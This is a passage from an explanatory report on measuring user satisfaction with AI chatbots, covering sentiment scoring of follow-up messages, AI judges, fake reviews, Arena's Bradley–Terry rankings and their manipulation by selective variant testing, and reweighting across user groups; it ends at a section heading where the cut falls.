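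Money is usually better spent on raising the response rate than on enlarging the sample. With reminders and a small payment, perhaps 92% of satisfied users and 87% of the others would answer. The measured share of satisfied users would then be 61.3%, compared with a true share of 60%, and 445 invitations would be enough to get 400 answers.

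## Satisfaction read from users' conversations with AI

Few users click thumbs up or down or answer a survey, but anyone who continues a conversation with a chatbot has to write another message. Researchers have therefore begun to run sentiment analysis on these messages, treating each one as a judgment of the answer before it. But users write these messages to get something done, and judge the previous answer only incidentally, if at all.

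### The Google developer study

Nam and colleagues tested the idea on Google's internal coding assistant, Cider Chat. They randomly sampled 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests between March and May 2025. These developers wrote about 36,000 messages in about 6,300 conversations. Nam and colleagues scored them in four steps:

1. They skipped the first message of each conversation, because there was no answer yet for it to react to. This left 83% of the messages.
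2. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rated each remaining message on the five-level scale from −1 to 1.
3. If the rating was negative, a second prompt separated the developer's own words from any pasted error log, and the model rated only those words.
4. A conversation's score was the average of its message scores.

The third step was necessary because the model often mistook error logs for anger, but it also discards evidence. If a developer pastes only a new error, no words remain to rate, even when the assistant's last suggestion caused the error. In its guide for human labellers, the team counts such an error as a sign of dissatisfaction.

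The software labelled 7% of all messages negative, 1% positive and 75% neutral. About 8% therefore indicated whether the developer was satisfied, more than 13 times the share of answers that developers rated with a thumbs up or down (0.6%). A third of the conversations got no score because the developer wrote only one message.

To check the software's labels, two of the researchers read 50 messages per category along with the surrounding conversation. The software's labels matched theirs in 75% of cases overall (85% for negative messages, 75% for neutral ones and 69% for positive ones).

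The errors among "neutral" messages matter most because that group is so large. If the figures are shares of the software's own labels, as the sampling suggests, a quarter of the "neutral" messages expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. That would be about 19% of all messages, compared with fewer than 7% that the software correctly labelled positive or negative. The software would have missed nearly three such messages for each one it labelled correctly. Only 50 neutral messages were checked, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 4.

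The comparison with thumbs is even smaller. The developers had rated about 200 answers, but only 32 of these were followed by a message that the sentiment score classed as positive or negative. The two kinds of feedback agreed more often than chance would explain. The test result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, though with so few cases the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.2 or as high as 0.7.

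The team also found a correlation of 0.15 between a developer's average sentiment over four weeks and whether they used the assistant at all in the next four. The correlation is statistically significant, but sentiment accounts for only about 2% of the variation in who kept using the assistant.

Nam and colleagues present the method as a way to find conversations worth studying and don't recommend it as a standalone metric, which fits their results. A product team looking for failures to investigate can use a list that is 85% correct and loses little if it is incomplete, but a satisfaction score also depends on the messages the software missed.

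### How often users give feedback, and how much software finds

Figures from different classifiers are hard to compare. At Google, negative messages outnumbered positive ones by seven to one. For ChatGPT, positive follow-ups were more than four times as common as negative ones by mid-2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a summary of the study by Chatterji and colleagues. This doesn't show that people like ChatGPT better, because the two classifiers may define "neutral" differently and the ratio also varies with the type of conversation. ChatGPT's ratio of positive to negative follow-ups was seven to one in conversations about self-expression and much lower in technical help.

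Liu and colleagues defined feedback broadly, counting praise and any message that rephrases a request, points out an error (with or without a correction) or asks for clarification. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from Chatbot Arena and WildChat. In the WildChat conversations, 30 of the 34 second user messages contained feedback. In the Chatbot Arena conversations, 43 of 74 did, but those conversations came from an earlier dataset of feedback examples, so they probably contain more feedback than usual. In both sources, feedback was more common later in the conversation, and little of it was positive.

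Other estimates are far lower. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite an automated search of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations that found feedback in about 4%. They interviewed 16 regular users about why people give so little useful feedback. The barriers they identified include difficulty verifying an answer and explaining what is wrong with it.

Part of the difference between these estimates may come from feedback that software misses. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that people had labelled as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. Two human labellers agreed fairly well on the same task, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70. A current model would probably come much closer to the human labels.

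But human labellers can also miss what a user thought. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of 824 English messages, 17.8% followed such an answer. The researchers had software rank the messages by how likely they were to follow one, then calculated the ranking's average precision. Random guessing would score about 17.8%.

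GPT-5.1 scored 26% when it saw only the user's message. A small model trained on the data scored 33%, but the same kind of model scored 32% when it saw the AI's answer without the user's reaction. In this test, the user's message was hardly more informative than the AI's answer. The dataset is small, so a larger one might show a clearer advantage.

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded users' reactions directly by having 1,058 people chat with one of 20 models and write private notes about what they thought of the answers. The notes contained 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in the messages. Writing notes may have made people more critical, but the gap suggests that much dissatisfaction never appears in a conversation. Three leading models also guessed the reactions from the conversation, including the user's next message when there was one, and their guesses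 averaged 2.54 for similarity to the real notes on a scale from 1 to 5.

### User feedback and AI judges

Liu and colleagues also tested whether feedback could improve a model. They took answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write two new versions of each, one using the complaint and one from scratch. They then scored both with a reward model, which is trained to score answers as people would. The version written with the complaint scored higher in only 48% of cases when the reward model was given the complaint, and in 19% when it wasn't.

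Training a small model, Vicuna, on the answers that used complaints gave mixed results. Compared with training on answers written from scratch, it raised the model's score on the short questions of the benchmark MT-Bench but lowered it on the longer tasks of WildBench, from 28.7 to 24.5 with the Arena data. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Praise was also unreliable, because some users praised a model for complying with a harmful request.

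Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such results underrate feedback because the AI judges are at fault. To test this, they needed answers with known errors. They started with a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code, mathematics and logic, and had another model insert one error at a time:

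- It reversed a cause and its effect.
- It removed a crucial detail, such as the condition in a database command that limits which records the command deletes.
- It replaced a name or number with a plausible wrong one.
- It reversed a logical relation, such as "only if true" to "only if false".

The model that inserted the error (the "large model" in the table below) also wrote a short complaint, in the style of a hurried user, explaining how to fix it. It and a smaller model then tried to improve each corrupted answer with and without the complaint. Neither saw the original answer. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from public conversations.

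The table's last column covers only cases where the version written with the complaint fixed the problem and the other version didn't. A reliable judge should nearly always prefer the fixed version.

| Answers and model | Fixed without complaint | Fixed with complaint | Judge preferred the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted answers, large model | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Corrupted answers, small model | 49% | 81% | 81% |
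| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The corrupted answers are good evidence that an accurate complaint helps. Even a complaint that only said the answer was wrong raised the large model's success rate by about 3 points and the small model's by 10. But the complaints came from a model that had information about the error, so this part of the study can't show how often users would notice such errors.

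The results for real complaints are less certain. An AI judge counted a new answer as fixing the problem if it addressed the complaint, which favours the version written with the complaint in view. This judge agreed well with a human check on the corrupted answers (kappa 0.81), but much less on the real complaints (kappa 0.24). Some "fixed" answers may therefore not have been better, and the judge that rejected them may sometimes have been right.

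The paper's title also overstates its results. When an AI judge compared an original answer with its corrupted copy, it preferred the original at least 97% of the time, so judges can detect these errors when little else differs. They did worse when the two answers also differed in style, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs that the judges favoured polish over corrected content.

This is a reason for evaluators to keep users' complaints even when an AI judge rates the answers highly. The judge may have missed an error, or the user may have had a need the judge couldn't see.

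### Four hard cases

#### A correction that is only a change of mind

Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The answer was wrong if the first request already said "vegan"; otherwise, the user has added a requirement. The second message could have the same wording and sentiment in both cases.

An AI filter judged that only 48% of the real complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question, and that the rest were personal preferences or depended on the user's situation. In a human check, 86% of the filter's decisions were correct.

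A better classifier could fix most of this problem by reading the whole conversation. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study of coding agents, gives its AI labeller a suitable rule. A message doesn't count as pushback if the user is supplying "information the agent could not have had", and the labeller must consider what the agent had just done as well as the user's tone. Some cases would still be debatable, such as when a good assistant would have asked for the missing detail first.

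Even real corrections don't always mean that a conversation went badly. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions between programmers and coding agents. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted or pushed back in half of their turns. Yet an AI labeller gave 87.5% of all sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. Programmers seem to routinely correct agents as they work with them, so the share of corrections would be a poor measure of satisfaction.

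#### Thanks as a habit

Google's labelling guide counts "thanks!" as a sign of satisfaction, but some people thank a chatbot whatever it does. Suppose two users are each satisfied with 70% of the answers they get. The first says thanks after 90% of the satisfying answers and 30% of the others, so a thank-you raises the probability that the answer was satisfying from 70% to 87.5%. The second says thanks after 90% of both kinds, so a thank-you leaves the probability at 70%.

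A classifier could partly correct for this if it had data on each user's habits. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) describes an evaluator that uses a person's earlier interactions to estimate their satisfaction with a new answer. Such an evaluator could learn to ignore the second user's thanks, but it would then need some other sign of what that user thought, which a better classifier can't supply if the user gives none.

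#### A silent user who leaves

If a user doesn't write again after getting an answer, no classifier can tell from their words whether they were satisfied. A developer who asks for a command might close the window because it worked or because it was useless, and the conversation may look the same either way. A classifier could check the command for errors, but that would measure its correctness, not the user's reaction.

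Leaving out people who give up can raise a score considerably. The mean success rating in SWE-chat was 73.2 out of 100, but the dataset includes only sessions that the logging software captured. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 10% of all sessions were abandoned, missing from the data and deserving of a zero, the mean would fall to 65.9. If 30% were, it would fall to 51.2.

Behaviour outside the conversation can also show whether a user was satisfied. A user who asks the same question in a new chat an hour later probably didn't get what they needed. Without such evidence, the company has to ask a random sample of users whether they were satisfied, including those who wrote only once, and some of them won't reply.

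#### A long conversation

At Google, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten user messages, compared with six for positive conversations and four for neutral ones. Nam and colleagues suggest that length could therefore be a sign of trouble. Part of the difference may arise because a longer conversation has more chances to include a complaint. About 8.4% of the scored messages were negative. If every scored message had the same chance of being negative, 23% of four-message conversations would contain at least one negative message, compared with 55% of ten-message conversations.

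Some long conversations are repeated attempts to fix a problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, studied 378 coding conversations and found that satisfaction, which was mostly estimated by an AI model, fell as conversations got longer. Fixing bugs made up at most 15% of the tasks in conversations with two to four turns, but more than a quarter in those with six.

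In the everyday conversations in ThoughtTrace, by contrast, most messages extended or built on an earlier task, and the share of approving reactions in users' private notes rose from 67% early in a conversation to 79% late in it. People seem to have continued because the conversation was useful, although the share may also have risen because unhappy users left earlier.

A better classifier could separate many of these cases by looking at what happens during the conversation instead of counting messages. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) reports that satisfaction dropped most when users kept asking for much the same thing while the answers became less relevant. But repetition isn't conclusive either. In the data that Saito and colleagues used, one user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then for "5 more", and reported being dissatisfied with the answer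 to the first of these requests. Another user told the chatbot that it had the wrong television programme, but didn't mark the answer as dissatisfying.

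## Fake reviews, rigged votes and selective testing

A user who tells a chatbot that it got a date wrong has little reason to lie, because hardly anyone else will see the message. Public ratings bring in customers, so companies and their rivals have a reason to distort them. Premise 4 requires feedback to be sincere and independent, and it can fail in four ways:

- Invented feedback: people post reviews for money or to help a friend, or software writes them, without any real experience of the product.
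- Coordinated feedback: real users all post at once, for example to protest against a price rise.
- Influence: people see the existing rating and adjust their own towards it.
- Selection: the rated company decides which results the public sees.

### Invented reviews

A good fake looks like a genuine review, so researchers can rarely count fakes directly. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) instead compared reviews of the same hotels on two travel sites. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a room through it, while anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, which made faking much cheaper there. Small independent hotels also had less to lose if caught than chains, which risked the reputation of all their hotels.

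Compared with Expedia, TripAdvisor had more five-star reviews of independent hotels with small owners, and more one- and two-star reviews of the hotels near them. The researchers estimated that such a hotel had about seven extra favourable reviews and its neighbour about six extra unfavourable ones. The average hotel had about 120 reviews. The true numbers could be higher, because the method can't detect faking that all hotels do equally.

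*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) studied Boston restaurant reviews that Yelp's filter had flagged as suspicious, about 16% of the total. Restaurants had more suspicious praise when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and chains had less. Suspicious criticism increased with competition. The filter flags some honest reviews and misses some fakes, so the actual share of fake reviews could be higher or lower than 16%.

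If AI apps follow the same pattern, fake ratings will mainly distort the scores of small, new apps. An app with 50 genuine ratings that average 3.5 stars needs ten fake five-star ratings to reach 3.75, while an app with a million ratings and the same average would need 200,000.

Sellers can easily buy fake reviews. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for a Canadian campaign group, describes markets that operate openly on Facebook, where businesses offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews. Language models also make it easy to write many reviews that don't repeat each other. DoubleVerify, a company that sells fraud detection to advertisers, reported in 2024 that it had found more than three times as many apps with AI-written fake reviews as in the same period of 2023. That count depends on which fakes the company can recognise and doesn't show what share of app reviews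 are fake.

In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has banned fake reviews, including AI-written ones, since October 2024. It also prohibits businesses from suppressing reviews because they are negative, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Early Reviews Are In* (2026) explains. The FTC can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

Enforcement began slowly, and the FTC's first public step was to send warning letters to ten unnamed companies in December 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) reports that the letters mentioned companies that paid employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family, and reviews by people who had never used the product. In November 2026 the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC claims,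 including that it suppressed negative reviews, according to Newsroom America. The claims also covered shipping and supply chains, so the sum is a poor guide to what a company would pay for suppressing reviews alone.

### Campaigns and visible ratings

In May 2024, players of the game Helldivers 2 posted more than 200,000 negative reviews on the game store Steam within days of learning that they would need a PlayStation account. Sony, the publisher, dropped the requirement. The reviewers were real customers with a real complaint, but the gameplay had not changed.

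A campaign of this kind can quickly change an AI app's rating. If an app has 10,000 ratings that average 4.5 stars and 1,000 users give it one star over a new message limit, the average falls to 4.2. Deleting these ratings would hide a real problem with the terms of sale. Valve, which runs Steam, leaves such reviews visible, but its default score excludes reviews from periods when it considers the reviewing off-topic. An analyst can report the score with and without the campaign, and state what the complaints are about. The usual margin of error doesn't apply to the combined score, because it assumes each person decided independently to post.

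Earlier ratings can also influence later ones, even when nobody organises a campaign. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a randomised experiment with 101,281 comments on a social news site. They gave some new comments one fake upvote, gave others one fake downvote and left the rest alone. The upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. The downvote had no lasting effect, because other readers corrected it.

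Random assignment rules out that the upvoted comments were better to begin with. The 25% figure may not apply to app stores, where people rate a product they have used, but the mechanism could be similar if they see the average rating before giving their own. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and follow-up messages avoid this problem because users normally can't see other people's feedback.

### How Arena ranks models

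Arena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena, also prevents users from seeing other people's verdicts before they vote. Visitors see two anonymous answers to their prompt and can vote for the better one, a tie or "both bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and votes from people who already know the names don't affect the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry method to estimate every model's strength from all the votes together, because counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The odds that one model beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. If A beats C three times out of four, its odds are 3 to 1. If B beats C two times out of three, its odds are 2 to 1. A's odds against B are then 3 to 2, a 60% chance of winning, even if no voter has compared them. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

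Arena reports the strengths on a scale like the one for chess players, on which a model with a lead of d points wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A system with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins 51.4%, so systems separated by a few points near the top of the table are almost evenly matched.

### Testing many variants and publishing one

Even with blind voting, a company can choose which model to publish. On Arena, companies could test variants privately, see the scores and publish only the best one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports, from data on two million Arena comparisons, that Meta had 27 private variants on the site in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and that Google had 10 between January and March.

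The best of many scores tends to be too high, even if the variants are identical. Suppose a company tests 27 copies of the same model, and each score has a margin of error of 20 points (a standard deviation of about 10). The highest of the 27 scores is on average two standard deviations above the true value, so the company would publish a score about 20 points too high.

In practice, variants differ in true strength. If those strengths also have a standard deviation of 10, the best score will be about 28 points above their average. Half of this lead is luck, which disappears when new people vote, and the other half is a real advantage with Arena's voters.

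Singh and colleagues tested the role of luck by submitting the same model twice. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a company that picks the best of several scores exploits that noise.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues reported two different simulated gains, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 from 20. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much variation the researchers chose to put into the simulation. It estimated that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to zero with fresh votes. Arena's objection to the simulation is sound, but fresh votes remove only the part of the gain that comes from luck. Arena considers the rest useful because it helps companies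 find their best model. That model may not be the best one for users, though, if it won by pleasing people without serving them well.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Eight of the paper's 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

#### Unequal access to data

Private testing also gives companies more prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received less than 30% combined. The prompts are useful because people repeat them. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

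To find out how much such data helps, the team trained three versions of a small model. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using an AI judge to compare its answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B. The share of comparisons won rose from 23.5% for the version trained without Arena data to 49.9% for the one with 70% Arena data in its training mix. Between the same two versions, the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

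Arena pointed out that no people voted in this test, so it doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the real site. The test does suggest that a company can make its model better at Arena's kind of prompt without making it better in general.

#### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy. Arena replied that it had published its rules in March 2024. Those rules, written by LMSYS (2024), which ran the site at the time, did let companies test unreleased models anonymously and withdraw them. But Arena also promised in its reply to "explicitly state" that companies may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules hadn't made this clear.

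A related dispute arose because Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to voters. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Companies that want a score before a model's full public release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records another change from September 2025. If a company tested a model anonymously before releasing it, Arena labels the score "preliminary" until enough people have voted since the release. The new votes reduce the effect of luck on the score but may not remove it. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones, about half of the original error remains.

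Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to limit private variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. Arena has done neither. Its current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let companies test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. Arena does now list the models it has retired, as Singh and colleagues had requested.

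### How few votes can change the top rank

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change first place. On a Chatbot Arena dataset, two were enough. The table compares this with other AI rankings and with basketball results:

| Dataset | Votes or games removed | Total | Share |
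|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (images) | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (expert voters) | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

In both of the Chatbot Arena votes, a leading version of GPT-4 lost to a model ranked below 40th. A vote changes a model's score more when the result is more surprising. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score almost twice as much as a loss to an equal opponent would.

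Removing two votes at random would almost never change the ranking; the researchers searched for the votes whose removal would change it most. The two models that swapped places were versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores, so it would have been more accurate to call them tied. MT-bench's rankings were harder to change by removing votes, perhaps because experts judged answers to 80 carefully chosen questions.

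Some votes contain almost no information about quality. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found more than 1,000 Arena prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of them. Huang and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

Deliberate manipulation can change the rankings more with fewer votes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) estimated that adding a few hundred rigged votes to 1.7 million real ones could significantly change the top ranks. A team led by Yangsibo Huang (2025), which included Arena's developers, estimated that changing a model's rank would take roughly a thousand votes. Both estimates come from simulations on past votes, so they show how sensitive the ranking is but aren't evidence that anyone has rigged it. Blind voting offers limited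 protection, because Huang's team could tell which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time.

Yangsibo Huang's team proposed requiring voters to log in, limiting how fast they can vote and detecting malicious voting. In July 2025, Arena strengthened its filters for repeated prompts and for conversations in which users ask a model to identify itself. Since September 2025, it has also removed votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

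### Which defences carry over to reviews

The hotel study is good evidence for requiring proof of use, since fake reviews seem to have been rarer where reviewers had to pay for a room. Installing a free AI app takes almost no effort, so a history of real conversations would be a better requirement than installation. The company holds that history but also benefits from good ratings, so someone independent would need to check it. Verification can't stop a company from rewarding real users for praise, and it shouldn't exclude real users who join a protest.

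Reviews can't be blind in the way Arena's votes are, because reviewers know which product they have used. An app store could still hide the average rating until a user has posted their own, which would reduce herding. A company could show randomly chosen users two unlabelled answers inside its own app. That would remove the influence of brand names, but users would judge only single answers, not months of use.

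Filters for abnormal behaviour carry over easily but can introduce errors. Suppose 900 genuine reviews average 3.5 stars and 100 fakes all give five, for an overall average of 3.65. A filter that removes 80 of the fakes and, by mistake, a random 45 of the genuine reviews lowers the average to 3.53. If those 45 are all one-star reviews, perhaps because angry users write short, similar texts, the average becomes 3.66, slightly further from the truth than with no filter. Analysts should have people check a random sample of the removed reviews, and compare the star ratings of removed and remaining reviews.

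The case for publishing every tested variant applies equally to a company that tries 20 versions of its app on users and advertises the satisfaction score of the best one. The company can avoid reporting a score inflated by lucky selection if it chooses the version with one group of users and measures its score with another. Readers also need to know how many versions the company tried and whether it decided in advance which score to publish.

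## What an average over different kinds of users means

Even if nobody manipulates the ratings, their average depends on who gives them. The first half of premise 5 is that a score means the same across people. Suppose model M satisfies 80% of programmers and 60% of casual users, while model N satisfies 60% of programmers and 75% of casual users:

| Programmers' share of users | Satisfied with M | Satisfied with N |
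|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 70.5% |
| 60% | 72% | 66% |

N leads in the first row and M in the second, although neither model changed. The lead switches when programmers make up about 43% of users. Both rows are correct, so you can't say which model is better on average without specifying the mix of users.

The mix of uses differs a lot between platforms. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of Arena prompts concerned software development or AI. Only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming, according to *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University article on the study by Chatterji and colleagues. The two categories don't match exactly, but programming clearly makes up a far larger share of prompts on Arena.

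### Tasks, tastes and scales

M's higher score among programmers could have three causes. M may write better code, it may give the kind of answer that programmers like on any subject, or programmers may be quicker to say they are satisfied. The third can't be the whole explanation here, because programmers are satisfied with N less often than casual users are. But a company that had tested only M couldn't rule it out.

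Differences in tasks are the easiest to handle, because an analyst can score each task separately. Jung and colleagues sorted Arena prompts into 53 categories and ranked the models in each. The ranking for home maintenance nearly matched the overall one, with a correlation above 0.93. For data processing and analysis, the correlation was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for this category. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics.

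People also want different things from the same task, so an average taste close to zero can hide strong preferences in both directions. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated these tastes from 115,396 English-language Arena votes. A user with average tastes would prefer an answer with a table to an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, but the estimates imply that 42% of users prefer the answer without the table and 46% dislike emoji.

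Third, users differ in how they use the scale. If 30% of product A's reviewers rate everything one star lower than others would, and only 10% of product B's do, A's average will be 0.2 stars lower for the same quality. Harsh reviewers affect the comparison less when both products have the same share of them, because they lower both averages equally.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) found that most survey respondents treated the steps of a scale as roughly equal, and that deviations had little to do with age, income or other background characteristics. But some respondents can still be harsher than others, since someone who always answers one point lower than everyone else also uses equal steps.

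Rasch models estimate each rater's severity separately from the qualities of what they rate. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applied one to ratings of hateful comments and found that all nine AI models it tested called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. Replacing human raters with an AI judge can therefore change a score even if the judge ranks everything in the same order as they did.

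An analyst needs several ratings from the same person, or several people's ratings of the same answers, to tell a harsh rater from a bad product. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) has several ratings from each of its 1,500 participants, who rated answers from several models. Each rating includes the participant's anonymous ID, so an analyst can subtract each person's average from their ratings. This adjustment isn't possible for someone who has reviewed only one AI app.

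### HUMAINE and reweighting

Pairwise votes avoid most of the problem with scales, because even a harsh voter has to choose between the same two answers. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) used such votes in their HUMAINE study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, to measure how much groups of people disagree. All three work at Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants.

The researchers paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain £9 an hour to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same three or more messages to two anonymous models, and then picked the better model, or a tie, on four specific criteria and overall. The researchers recruited separately for 22 groups, defined by country and either age, ethnicity or politics, and collected roughly 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons for each group.

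The analysis extends the Bradley–Terry method in two ways. It gives each model an overall strength plus adjustments for the participant's age, ethnic group and politics. Model A's advantage over model B for a given participant is

η = difference in overall strength + (difference in summed adjustments) / √3

The analysis also treats ties as a separate outcome. The probabilities of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are in the ratio e^η : ν : e^(−η), where a higher ν means more ties. When there is little evidence that a group differs from the rest, its adjustments stay close to zero, which prevents a few unusual votes from producing an extreme ranking for that group.

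#### Post-stratification

The last step is post-stratification, which reweights the groups to match their shares of the population. Suppose a panel of 500 programmers and 500 casual users rates M and N from the example above. Before weighting, M leads 70% to 67.5%. If programmers are only 30% of the population, the analyst gives each programmer a weight of 0.6 (30/50) and each casual user a weight of 1.4 (70/50). The result is 66% for M and 70.5% for N, as in the first table. Because the weights are unequal, the 1,000 answers give only about as much precision as 860 unweighted ones.

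HUMAINE weights its adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics by population share and adds the results. This method can't capture a preference found only in a combination of groups, such as young Republicans. Petrova and colleagues also describe all their weights as census data, although neither country's census collects data on party politics.

#### What HUMAINE found

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium was first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it was fifth in the US and tenth in Britain.

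Ranks exaggerate some of these differences, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores and could swap places by chance. But the groups were similar in size on all three dimensions, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why age mattered about twice as much as the other two.

Participants declared a tie in only 10% of overall comparisons but in 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that either ordinary conversations rarely reveal differences in safety or the models were similar. In both cases, an overall vote provides little evidence about freedom from risk. The overall tie rate rose with age, from 9.7% among the youngest participants to 12.5% among the oldest, so people also differ in how readily they choose a winner.

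#### What reweighting cannot fix

Reweighting doesn't correct for differences between the people sampled from a group and the rest of that group, which is a problem for paid panels too. People who do online tasks for money are probably more comfortable with computers than others of the same age, and a census doesn't record that. Suppose a model satisfies 50% of over-55s who are comfortable with computers and 30% of those who aren't. If 90% of the over-55s on the panel are comfortable with computers, the panel will show that 48% of over-55s are satisfied. If only half of all over-55s are comfortable with computers, the true figure is 40%.

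PRISM's recruiters also used Prolific. They matched their British and American samples to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but the dataset as a whole still leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people, according to *PRISM-X* (2026).

Paid participants also have to think of something to ask, while real users usually arrive with a problem. In HUMAINE, 71.5% of conversations were requests for information. Reweighting the participants doesn't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks, but an analyst could reweight the tasks too.

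### What a pooled vote measures

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a Bradley–Terry ranking measures when it pools votes from people who want different things. They call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data "hidden context", for example a voter's income. They proved that, with unlimited votes and every pair of options compared equally often, the method ranks options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

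Suppose 60% of users rank three models in the order X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X:

| Model | Preferred to X | Preferred to Y | Preferred to Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Model Y ranks first, although 60% of users prefer model X to Y. X would rank first if model Z were left out, even though no user likes Z best.

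X's supporters could also change the result by voting dishonestly. If they all chose Z over Y, Y's average would fall to 40% and X would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counts create this incentive, although Arena's anonymous answers make it harder to act on.

Putting Y first could be right, because the 40% of users who rank X last may dislike it intensely. Votes don't record how much an answer matters to each user. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users vote on whether it should mention Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from richer families and each lose one point of usefulness from the extra text, while the other 20% each gain 20 points. Mentioning the grants raises average usefulness by 3.2 points but loses the vote by 80% to 20%.

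A pooled vote ranks options by average benefit if the differences between people are random noise that is similar for every option. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the correct order from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Numerical ratings of how much each answer helped could recover it, but only if a point means the same amount of help for everyone. An analyst therefore has to choose between votes, which don't record how strongly people prefer an answer, and ratings, which depend on how each person uses the scale.

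### The case for maximal lotteries

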